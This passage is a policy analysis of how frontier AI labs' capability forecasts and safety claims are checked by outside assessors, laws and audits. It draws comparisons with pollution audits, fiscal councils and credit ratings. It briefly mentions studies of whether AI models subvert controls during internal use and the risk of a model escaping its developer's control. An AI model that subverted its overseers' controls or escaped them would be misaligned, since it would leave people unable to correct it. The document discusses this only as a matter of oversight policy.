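Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, though he praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But he objects that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September, and he worries that the company is backing away from that pledge.

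The sharpest criticism is that assessors had too little contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots. This access is particularly important for forecasts, because an official document may contain only the final estimate, while the messages could show that a colleague thought it was too low, or that someone changed it after hearing about a launch date.

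OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. These are fair points for a first attempt. Slack messages contain personal and commercial information unrelated to safety, and a company may reasonably want to test its security arrangements with a few outsiders before letting them see more. But Altman had promised the access two months earlier without these qualifications.

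The disagreement became much more serious in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already considered the pilot's terms below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

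*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access that OpenAI intended to give. Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision during discussions. Nightingale agreed with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the claims in Apollo's scope.

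Both accounts could be partly accurate, since Chen was describing initial access and Meinke the full scope as he understood it. The difference still matters because of the four-month limit. If the two sides spend six weeks agreeing on wider access, they will have used more than a third of the time. Suppose, for example, that training has five stages and a problem is equally likely to begin in any of them. An assessor who sees only one stage then has at most a 20% chance of observing where it began. Apollo also can't learn from one model's training whether models subvert controls during internal use.

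The public learned about the dispute within three weeks of the announcement, while there was still time to change the terms. Under the 2025 confidentiality clauses, Apollo might have had to keep quiet. But Chen's reaction suggests that an assessor that uses its freedom to speak publicly may strain its relationship with the company, which decides whether to invite it back.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

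In October 2026, before the pilot began, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They also feared OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied this, saying it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and had not abandoned the commitment.

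The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

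Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for sharing confidential material, even with an organisation it works with, but it could also use a vague confidentiality rule to get rid of a critic. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of self-regulation. That conclusion doesn't depend entirely on who is right about the three researchers, because the company investigated the case, interpreted its own rules and imposed the penalty.

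The case affects embedded assessment whichever version is true, because employees deciding whether to talk frankly to an assessor don't know the full facts either. They know that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs, and that one of them says it was over his contact with METR, now an assessor in the pilot. Even an employee who believes OpenAI's account may conclude that it is hard to tell which conversations are forbidden, and dangerous to get it wrong.

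Suppose an assessor asks to interview 40 people about a capability forecast, and 12 of them (30%) think it is too low. If only a quarter of these doubters agree to talk, while three quarters of the other 28 do, the assessor will hear from three doubters and 21 people who are satisfied, so doubters will make up 12.5% of those interviewed. The interviews would understate doubt among the staff even though nobody lied or hid a document. An approved list of interviewees could make this worse if the managers who draw it up leave out likely critics.

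OpenAI prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns, runs an anonymous reporting line and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, but METR and Apollo are not government agencies. These rules do little to help an employee who wants to tell Apollo about a problem without their manager knowing, because Apollo must involve OpenAI if the employee is not on the approved list.

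Anthropic promises in its policy to provide anonymous channels for reporting breaches and to protect people who report them from retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. The company has also promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would discourage employees from publicly raising safety concerns. These protections are useful, but the reports go to people within the company. Under the rules for external review, reviewers have no right to interview staff, though Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their follow-up questions.

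### Whether reviewers can check predictions

No outside reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI has a stated right to see the predictions made before a model's training and score them afterwards. Reviewing the finished model does not test those predictions. Suppose a company privately gave its model a 10% chance of crossing a capability threshold, and a reviewer later agrees that it did not cross. The forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01. If the company had privately said 60%, the score would be 0.36, but the reviewer's report would be the same. Without the original number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the company forecast well or badly, or whether it ignored its own forecasters.

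Forecasts are not on Anthropic's list of review topics. Under its policy, each Risk Report must include a forward-looking section that covers plans for monitoring and reducing risk, but the section need not predict capabilities. A partial exception applies if Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors. It must then report what it knows about how its current and future models compare with theirs. A reviewer could therefore see some claims about future capabilities, though the policy doesn't require probabilities or a later check of those claims.

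METR has come closest to reviewing such predictions, since according to Zinner its October assessment drew on forecasts that Anthropic then redacted. METR could in principle compare those forecasts with the results when the models arrive, but to publish the comparison it would need access to the results and permission to reveal both sets of numbers, and Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee either.

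The OpenAI pilot is further from this kind of work because its initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards. Apollo and METR can examine checkpoints, so they may find a dangerous tendency before a model is finished, but this would not show what OpenAI had expected the model to be able to do. Transluce could ask for OpenAI's forecasts and report a refusal, but it has little reason to ask because its assessment concerns the quality of alignment tests.

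Outside assessors have the relevant expertise. Apollo's research list includes a paper on forecasting the capabilities of language-model agents, and METR publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Either could score a company's predictions if it received them before training and had access to comparable test results afterwards. The present agreements give assessors increasingly detailed evidence about what a model does, but only the company holds a record of what it predicted.

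## Laws on forecasting and independent audit

In Europe, AI companies share some of their predictions with outsiders. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. A provider can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for each signatory to give "estimates of timelines" for when it will have a model above the highest risk tier (essentially a capability threshold) that any of its existing models has reached.

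Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later by demanding information, access to a model or a recall. The Commission enforces the Act rather than the Code, so a signatory that skipped its forecast would mainly weaken its claim to comply with the Act.

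### What the European forecast must contain

A signatory can give its estimate as a range of dates or as a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It includes the estimate in its safety framework, and must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, and each update has a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed. The AI Office can therefore compare this year's estimate with last year's, so a company can't quietly replace a forecast that went wrong.

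The Code also requires a signatory to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must take account of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Suppose a company has set its limit at a test score of 65 to leave room for later improvements. If its earlier assessments were 10 points too low on average, it should lower the limit to 55. However, the Code doesn't require anyone to calculate that average.

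The forecasting duty has other gaps. Samwald and colleagues set no limit on how wide a range can be, so an estimate of "between six months and five years" might satisfy the wording while giving the AI Office almost no information. They also accept that information about future developments is "subject to change". A company has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only if it considers one necessary to deal with the risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information from that summary, and it would want to remove the expected date of a much stronger model.

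Companies may also use joint forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories has discussed combining estimates into an industry-wide view. This could correct one company's bias, but it could also hide the best-informed estimate. If one lab expects to exceed a tier in 6 months and four others expect to take 24, the average is just over 20 months, more than a year later than the lab closest to the danger expects.

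Someone at the AI Office also has to read the forecasts critically. When the Code came out, its chairs and vice-chairs warned that the office lacked the capacity for this. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that "it is nobody's job" at the office to follow the frontier of AI development and recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong technical record.

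### Roles inside the company and evaluators outside it

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A board committee or similar body oversees the process. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process, including risk assessments. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, assures the board that the process is adequate.

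The third role matters most for forecasts, because the executive who holds it "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or other core business that may create the risk. This gives risk assessors a partly independent reporting line, though their executive may still answer to the same chief executive as the head of product. A company that adopts all four roles is presumed to have met this part of the Code, and a company with a different structure may try to justify it. On pay, the Code only lists incentives that encourage "an unbiased assessment" as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture, so a signatory can still pay its risk assessors in shares.

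Outside evaluators must test a model before release, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The company must find that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and that it does not "reasonably foresee" any materially different way for the model to cause harm. The company's own prediction therefore helps determine whether an outsider examines the model. The second exception applies if the company searched early but could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception should rarely apply to a lab's strongest new model, but the second could matter, since few organisations can test for these abilities.

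The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. Evaluators need enough access, computing power and time. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests, which is much better than a few days before a launch. These evaluators examine the model, but they have no duty to examine the company's forecast of when the model would become dangerous.

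### Three American state laws

None of the three state laws on frontier AI requires a capability prediction. All three require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds. With each new model, these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them.

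California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and to protect whistleblowers, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. The reports cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, so they could give officials an early warning about unreleased models. But companies send summaries of any assessments they have made, and nothing requires them to assess a model they have not yet built.

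New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires summaries of internal-use assessments every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version left out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can consider further reporting requirements. That office might be able to ask for forecasts without a new law, although companies would probably contest the extent of its powers.

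The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027, but these two duties begin on 1 January 2028. Neither the company nor the auditor may have "a financial interest in the other party". The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

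| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | AI Act rules since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Forecast | Timeline for exceeding the next risk tier | No | No | No |
| Published framework | Summary, if needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports on internal use | In the report due at release | Summaries to the state | Summaries to the state | Summaries to the state |
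| Protection for staff who speak up | Non-retaliation, as a sign of a healthy culture | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside check | Tests of the model, with exceptions | No | No | Annual audit of compliance |
| Meaning of independence | No financial, operational or management dependence | None given | None given | No financial interest; fee not tied to result |

The two definitions of independence could lead to different results. An audit firm that earns 90% of its income from one lab but owns none of its shares would seem to fail the European test, because it depends on the lab financially. It might pass in Illinois, where the law expressly allows the lab to pay for the audit and doesn't limit how much of the firm's income can come from one client. The Illinois law also doesn't stop an auditor from taking a job at the lab the month after the audit.

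The Illinois protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, a group that should include most people who forecast dangerous capabilities. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people within the company. The company must also offer an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these provisions don't protect someone who takes the same concern to an outside evaluator such as METR.

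### Auditing the procedure and auditing the prediction

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. That is a real change, but the audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

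A procedural audit checks whether a company followed its own framework. Suppose two companies' frameworks require the safety team to estimate, before training, the chance that a model will cross each threshold, and require the chief executive to review the estimate. One team spends a month on the evidence and writes 10%. The other writes 10% after five minutes because a higher number would cause trouble. Both companies pass the audit if they record the figure on time and their chief executives sign it.

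In a substantive audit, the auditor would check whether the evidence supported the 10% forecast. They would need to see the forecast and everything the forecasters knew when they made it, look for tests the forecasters left out, and make an independent estimate from the same material. Later, someone with no stake in the answer would have to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Lawmakers have good reasons to prefer procedure. An auditor can clearly establish whether a document existed on a certain date, but two competent auditors could estimate probabilities of 10% and 30% from the same evidence, and nobody might ever show which was better. If a state fined companies for honest forecasts that turned out wrong, companies would stop giving numbers or make every forecast alarmingly high. A procedural audit can also catch some dishonesty. If a framework requires dated records of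 every estimate, an auditor can notice that a figure fell from 30% to 10% the day after a launch meeting.

Each company writes its own framework, and the penalties for breaking it encourage vague promises. In Illinois and New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that promises to record, score and publish its forecasts risks more violations than one that promises only to "consider likely future capabilities", which it could hardly fail to do. An auditor who can only compare the company's conduct with its framework cannot demand a better framework.

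European rules could partly correct this. If a company uses one framework for both Europe and Illinois, the document that the Illinois auditor checks would include the company's European timelines. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Illinois law, along with other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Even so, the auditor would only have to establish that the company had followed its process for estimating those timelines.

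Illinois and New York come closest to banning shading, since both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest, reasonable forecast of 10% would be exempt even if it proved wrong, but not if the team reported 10% while believing the probability was 30%. To prove bad faith, the state's attorney general would need evidence of what the forecasters believed, such as an earlier draft or a colleague's testimony. Neither state requires a forecast, so a company can avoid the risk of breaking the rule by not giving one.

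### The federal bills

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would rely on outside evaluators to periodically assess labs and their frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

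Because these evaluators would examine the models as well as the company, their work could be more substantive than an Illinois audit. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that they would not need a licence. Registration lets the government identify evaluators. Licensing would also let it reject incompetent evaluators and remove those who were too lenient with their clients, which matters more when the lab pays for the evaluation.

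Under the draft, the government could stop a release only by showing a court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The imminence requirement suits capability predictions poorly, because a forecast would have lost most of its value by the time the risk was imminent. For example, an evaluator who thought the next model had a 40% chance of crossing a weapons threshold would probably have nothing to report, since that model would not exist yet.

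The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which was already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. He also feared that passing it would forestall stronger rules later. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected "sensible policies" that the company had promoted openly since June.

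A government that could block any model on its own authority might use that power against a company it disliked, whereas a judge would make it produce evidence. This is a stronger reason to involve a court than to set the standard at imminent catastrophe, because a judge can also hear a case under a lower standard.

The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Anthropic told critics that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The wording matters for forecasts because, if Congress overrode the state requirements to report on internal use and put nothing similar in their place, officials would lose one of the few documents from which they might learn of a model's dangers before its release.

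### A forecast that turns out wrong

A hypothetical lab has signed the European Code and falls under all three state laws. In January 2028, its staff give the lab's next model a 10% chance of crossing a biological weapons threshold that none of the lab's models has reached. The lab concludes from its tests that the model does not cross the threshold, and outside evaluators agree. The lab releases the model on 1 March. On 1 June, university researchers show that, with better tools, the model gives novices enough dangerous help to cross the threshold. Nobody has been harmed.

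Before the release, the AI Office would probably know the most. It would have the lab's framework, with an estimate of when a model will exceed the tier. But that estimate is for whichever model exceeds it first, so the lab might have written "most likely 2029, possibly 2028" without mentioning this model or the 10%. California, New York and Illinois might each have a confidential summary of the risks from using the model internally. The public would know how the lab defines its threshold, but not how close the lab expected the model to come to it.

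On 1 March the lab would publish the report that all three states require, with a summary of the tests and a statement of how far outsiders took part. It would send the AI Office a fuller report the same day. If the office considered the lab to be acting in good faith, it could accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days, until 22 March, for the rest. In the full report, the lab must describe how more advanced models may differ from the current one, but it does not have to disclose what it had predicted about the model it had just released.

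After 1 June, the lab would have to update its European report within a reasonable time, because the university's finding would undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. It would have to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The lab would not have to report an incident in New York or Illinois, because both states define critical incidents mainly by harm, and discovering that a released model is more dangerous than expected does not count. If someone then used the model in an attack that killed more than 50 people, the lab would have to report the attack, but not the forecast, to both states within 72 hours and to California within 15 days.

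The Illinois audit would come last. If the auditor's report reached the lab on 30 November, the lab would have until 30 December, ten months after the release, to publish a redacted copy. Readers would learn from it whether the lab had followed its framework. The 10% forecast would appear only if the framework called for one, or if the auditor chose to discuss it and the lab did not redact it as a trade secret. Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator might have warned the Commerce Department sooner, but only after concluding that the danger was imminent.

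Suppose an employee leaks the lab's 10% forecast after the crossing has happened. Its Brier score is 0.81, which looks terrible, but things with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. Suppose also that an outsider had seen an 80% chance that the evidence justified a forecast of 10% and a 20% chance that it justified 40%. The crossing was four times as likely in the second case, so the outsider should now consider the two cases equally likely. That justifies examining the lab's evidence, but it does not prove that anyone deliberately lowered the forecast.

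Only a regulator with many forecasts could go much further, and the AI Office may be able to collect them. Signatories must set measurable tiers for at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If five labs each gave a yearly probability of exceeding the next tier for each risk, the office would have 20 forecasts a year and about 70 after three and a half years. That is roughly enough to detect a habit of reporting 19% when the honest figure is 30%, at least for the industry as a whole and if the labs' errors are largely independent. The office would have to insist on probabilities instead of loose ranges, and decide for itself whether each model had exceeded its tier.

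## Independent assessors in pollution control, public budgets and finance

From 2028, AI companies covered by the Illinois law will choose and pay their own auditors. A similar system began in 1996 in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, when the state's High Court required heavily polluting plants to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. In 2009 and 2010, economists and the state's pollution regulator stopped some of the plants from choosing and paying their auditors, to test whether the auditors would report more honestly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that they did.

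### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under the old system, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor despite some safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

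The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and a lottery moved about half of them to a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

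Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, while the engineers found that 59% did.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Plant chose the auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings | 19% | 14% |

The auditors reported dirty plants as just inside the pollution limit, where a reading attracts little attention, and seldom as completely clean. A forecaster who reports 19% when a 20% forecast would delay a launch does much the same thing. A regulator with hundreds of reports can see that readings cluster just below the limit. The engineers' readings ruled out the innocent explanation that plants had cleaned up just enough to comply.

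Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better auditors.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary), or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power unless the plant was far over the limit. More honest reports therefore reduced pollution where plants expected someone to act on them,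 but plants slightly over the limit had little reason to change.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced the parts as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. The parts also depend on one another. Without spot checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and without an adequate fee, auditors could not afford to take the measurements. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

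Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software so that neither plants nor officials could pick the auditor. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the state's new guidelines also require checks on the auditors' work. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopted random assignment in national rules but left fees to later guidelines. One clause still refers to audits that the audited company assigns. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules forbid financial ties between auditors and companies but do not mention the conflict of interest from how auditors are paid. The trial provides no evidence that random assignment would work without the rest of the package.

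Under the reform, plants could no longer hire, reward or dismiss their auditors, so the auditors' pay and reporting line were independent of the plants. The engineers' visits added an independent check on the auditors' results. The lesson about pay should also apply to AI evaluators who depend on a lab for their next contract. Gujarat's experience suggests that limits on repeat audits and the threat of losing a licence do little if nobody checks the results.

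Spot checks would be harder to copy. AI is easier to check than a factory in one respect, because a company can store a model and let a second team run exactly the same test. But a repeat test would confirm only the score, and the dispute is usually about whether that score means the model is dangerous. Direct evidence on that question, such as the laboratory trial with 153 novices, takes weeks to collect.

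Random checks also deter less when each assessor writes few reports. An audit team in Gujarat could cover up to 15 plants a year. If each plant's report had a 20% chance of being checked, the team had about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of at least one check. For an AI evaluator writing two reports a year, the chance would be 36%, so a regulator would have to check nearly all the reports. Random assignment also needs a pool of assessors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat, far more than the number of organisations able to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit a frontier lab but leave even fewer assessors free.

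The reform was cheap by comparison with its benefits. The researchers' tentative estimate was $1,300 in costs and $7,300 in benefits per plant.

### Official budget forecasts

A capability prediction is more like a budget forecast than an emissions reading, because nobody can check it when it is made. Governments also have an interest in what their forecasts show, since ministers can put off raising taxes or cutting spending if the finance ministry expects strong growth.

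*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so at longer horizons.

| Average over-optimism | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, as a share of national income (GDP) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Annual economic growth, in percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

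Honest forecasts are less accurate further into the future, but they should still be too high about as often as too low. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. The optimistic bias was also worse during booms, which officials tended to assume would last.

Budget rules meant to enforce discipline made over-optimistic forecasting worse. Eurozone countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that before the 2008 financial crisis, eurozone governments only once forecast a deficit above that limit two years ahead, although actual deficits exceeded it much more often. When European governments already had deficits above 3%, their forecasts for the next year were more over-optimistic in the eurozone than outside it, by about 1.7% of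 GDP.

This is some of the best evidence from outside AI for the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. A government over the limit could either make painful cuts or forecast that the deficit would soon shrink, and the forecast was much easier. However, countries did not join the euro at random, and the financial crisis hit several members especially hard. The 1.7% estimate also largely disappears when the analysis allows large deficits to affect euro members differently, because large deficits and breaches of the limit nearly always occur together.

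Frankel's preferred remedy comes from Chile, where one panel of experts estimates how far the economy is from its long-run trend and another estimates the long-run price of copper, the main export. The government must set its budget using their figures, but elected politicians still decide what to tax and where to spend. Chile's official forecasts were slightly pessimistic from 1977 to 2009, with growth beating the one-year forecast by 0.8 points on average, but the experts can't account for most of that record because Chile introduced its budget rule only in 2000. Chile saved much of its income from the copper boom of 2003 to 2008, which left it money to spend in the recession that followed.

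Many other countries have set up fiscal councils, independent bodies that make official forecasts or check the government's. Frankel and Schreger found less forecast bias in euro countries where an institution provided independent forecasts. In *Independent fiscal councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) used an International Monetary Fund dataset of councils and found tentative evidence that countries with councils make more accurate and possibly less optimistic forecasts. The direction of causation is uncertain, since a government that already wants honest forecasts is more likely to create a council.

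Councils also differ greatly in their powers. According to SUERF's *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, every EU country except Poland has a council that either produces the economic forecast or judges whether the government's is realistic. A council that only comments on a finished forecast has less influence than one that writes it. VoxEU's *Debunking fiscal alchemy* warns that a government may design a council as a smokescreen. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis observed in *What should fiscal councils do?* (2011) that no council had formal control over budget decisions. Their influence depends mostly on what the public and parliament do with their findings.

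In 2010 Britain moved its official forecasts from the Treasury to a new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), a cleaner separation than most countries have made. Frankel had found that Britain's budget forecasts for three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP. A 2011 law gives the OBR a right to the government information it needs and requires it to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. No outside reviewer at a frontier AI lab has comparable rights and duties.

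The OBR has still made large errors, most notably about productivity, the amount that workers produce in an hour. After the financial crisis it repeatedly forecast that productivity growth would recover to something like its earlier rate, but each time it did not. The OBR cut its forecast sharply in November 2017, and in November 2025 it lowered its medium-term forecast again, from 1.3% a year to 1.0%. Its forecasts were too optimistic, as a politician's might have been, even though it had no election to win. It expected a return to an old trend, and Todd made a related mistake when he only half believed that AI progress had departed from its old trend. Independent forecasters can still be wrong about how the world works, even when independence removes a motive for error.

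Politicians can also influence an independent forecast through the assumptions they give the forecasters. Members of the US Congress have passed tax cuts with expiry dates while openly intending to extend them. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, has to take the law as written, so its baseline forecast showed a smaller loss of revenue than if the cuts were extended. An AI company could similarly ask assessors to judge a model under strict access limits that the company expects to relax a few months after launch.

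Fiscal councils mainly give forecasters an independent reporting line, and the OBR's legal right to documents also gives it some independent access to information. Neither arrangement requires outsiders to make the final decision, so the example is useful for companies unwilling to give that up. The evidence applies best to predictions of test scores. National statistics show every year how far a budget forecast missed, and Frankel could study hundreds of forecasts, many of the same quantities. People would probably notice a fiscal council's bias or mistakes within a few years, but a panel forecasting dangerous capabilities could be wrong for much longer before anyone noticed.

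### Who pays for a credit rating

The researchers in Gujarat changed several things at once, whereas the history of credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays the assessor. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the large American agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) explains that Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. During those four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

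In the journal version of the study, Jiang and colleagues (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Moody's is a useful benchmark because a stronger economy or safer bonds should have raised both agencies' ratings. S&P might have changed in some other way that year, but its ratings rose only for bonds with lower credit quality or higher expected fees. A conflict of interest would produce that pattern, but a general change of method would not obviously do so.

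The comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that payment by issuers gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It found that bonds with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis.

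That defence shows that the agencies put bonds in roughly the right order, but not that they got the level of risk right. Suppose an agency gives three bonds default risks of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and the true risks are 1%, 5% and 20%. Its ranking is perfect, but it has understated every risk by a factor of four to ten. For an AI threshold decision, the level matters most. A company may correctly find that its new model is more dangerous than its last one and still wrongly conclude that both are below the threshold.

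Changing who pays can also replace one conflict of interest with another. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so an investor who wants a high yield may welcome a generous rating. An agency's owners can also create a conflict. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's, relative to S&P, gave more favourable ratings to important companies in which its two largest shareholders had invested. An AI evaluator that takes no payment from labs could therefore still have a conflict if its donors have invested in a lab.

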